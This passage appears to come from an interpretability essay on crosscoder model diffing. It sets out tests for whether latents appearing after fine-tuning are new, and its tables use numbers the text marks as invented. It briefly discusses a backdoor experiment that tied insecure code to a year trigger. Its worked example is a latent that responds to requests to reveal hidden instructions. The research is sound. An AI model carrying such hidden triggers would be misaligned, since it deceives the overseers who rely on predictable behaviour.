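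The planted behaviour was also not a new concept, because the model already wrote the insecure code in 53% of tests before fine-tuning, whichever year the comment gave. Fine-tuning mainly tied this behaviour to a particular year. Finding that link shows that the method can detect a new trigger, but not that it can distinguish a new direction from an old one.

Kumar's false-positive rate is for samples, but counting new features requires the rate for latents. If a test wrongly passes 0.1% of the old latents in a dictionary of 50,000 and correctly passes 16 of 20 new ones, about 50 of the 66 latents that pass are false alarms. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* measured errors among latents when it tested the dedicated design on artificial data.

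None of these experiments introduced a concept that was absent from the pretraining data. A researcher could do this by removing every example of some notation or language from a small model's pretraining data, then fine-tuning the model on the missing material. A second model, pretrained on the full data, would serve as the control. A good set of tests should detect new features in the first model and few or none in the second. An invented animal or person would be a weaker choice, because a model could represent it by combining concepts it already has.

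### One candidate taken through the tests

In an example with invented numbers, a crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version has a latent that activates when a user asks the model to reveal its hidden instructions. The activations have 2,000 dimensions, and the latent has a relative norm difference of 0.93.

| Test | Result for the candidate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Scaling ratio | 0.15 | near 0 if absent from the base model, near 1 if equally strong |
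| recurrence in small dictionaries | 4 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 for an average latent |
| recurrence in medium and large dictionaries | 19 of 20 runs | 14 of 20 for an average latent |
| fine-tuned-only latents in this crosscoder | 130 | 38 in the control pair |
| probe on base activations (F1) | 0.90 | 0.96 on chat activations |
| share rebuilt from eight base latents | 58% | 5% for random directions |
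| share inside the main 300 base dimensions | 70% | 15% for random directions |
| refusals when added to the chat model | 85% of harmless prompts | 2% without it |
| refusals when added to the base model | 6% of harmless prompts | 5% without it |

The latent recurs in nearly every dictionary large enough to include it, and it changes the chat model's behaviour, so it is probably not an accident. The control pair suggests that 38 of the 130 fine-tuned-only latents, or about 29%, are false positives, but it does not show which ones.

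The probe shows that the base model's activations already distinguish these requests from others. The Latent Scaling ratio can still be low, as it is here, because the base model may hold the information along a different direction. The eight base latents in the rebuilding test respond to secrets, written instructions, demands for disclosure and similar subjects. They recover 58% of the squared length, but the test does not show whether the remaining 42% is new.

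Steering with the two parts separately helps show whether the feature is new. The researcher scales them to the same length and adds each to the chat model's activations. The part rebuilt from base latents makes the model refuse 74% of harmless prompts, compared with 9% for the remainder. Most of the effect therefore comes from directions that the base model already had.

Under the four definitions, the evidence is against a wholly new direction but supports a new combination and a new effect. The combination appears new because the base model hardly activates the full direction on these requests. The effect appears new because only the chat model refuses when the researcher adds the direction. Calling the latent "new" without saying which definition is meant would omit most of these findings.

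### Reporting the count as a range

Applying every test to every latent would take a lot of work, so a researcher might report the number of fine-tuned-only latents under several settings and test a random sample of them more closely. The numbers in this table are also invented, and each range covers five seeds.

| Dictionary size | Cut-off 0.85 | Cut-off 0.90 | Cut-off 0.95 | Control pair, cut-off 0.90 |
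|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 60–85 | 35–50 | 5–9 | 8–14 |
| 64,000 | 190–260 | 110–150 | 12–25 | 30–45 |
| 256,000 | 420–610 | 240–330 | 30–55 | 95–150 |

A cautious range for the excess over the control runs from the lowest fine-tuning count minus the highest control count to the highest fine-tuning count minus the lowest control count. At a cut-off of 0.90, the excess is 21–42 latents in the small dictionary (about 0.13–0.26% of the dictionary), 65–120 in the medium one (about 0.10–0.19%) and 90–235 in the large one (about 0.04–0.09%). The number of apparently new latents rises with dictionary size while their share falls, so a single percentage from one crosscoder would be misleading.

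Suppose the researcher then tests 30 random fine-tuned-only latents from the medium dictionaries at the 0.90 cut-off, and 9 pass all the tests for a new direction. The 95% confidence interval for the share that would pass is about 17–48%. There are 110–150 latents labelled fine-tuned-only, so about 18 to 72 of them would be candidates for new directions at that size and cut-off. This range leaves out any new features that the dictionary failed to represent, and the tests' error rates are unknown until someone measures them on planted concepts.
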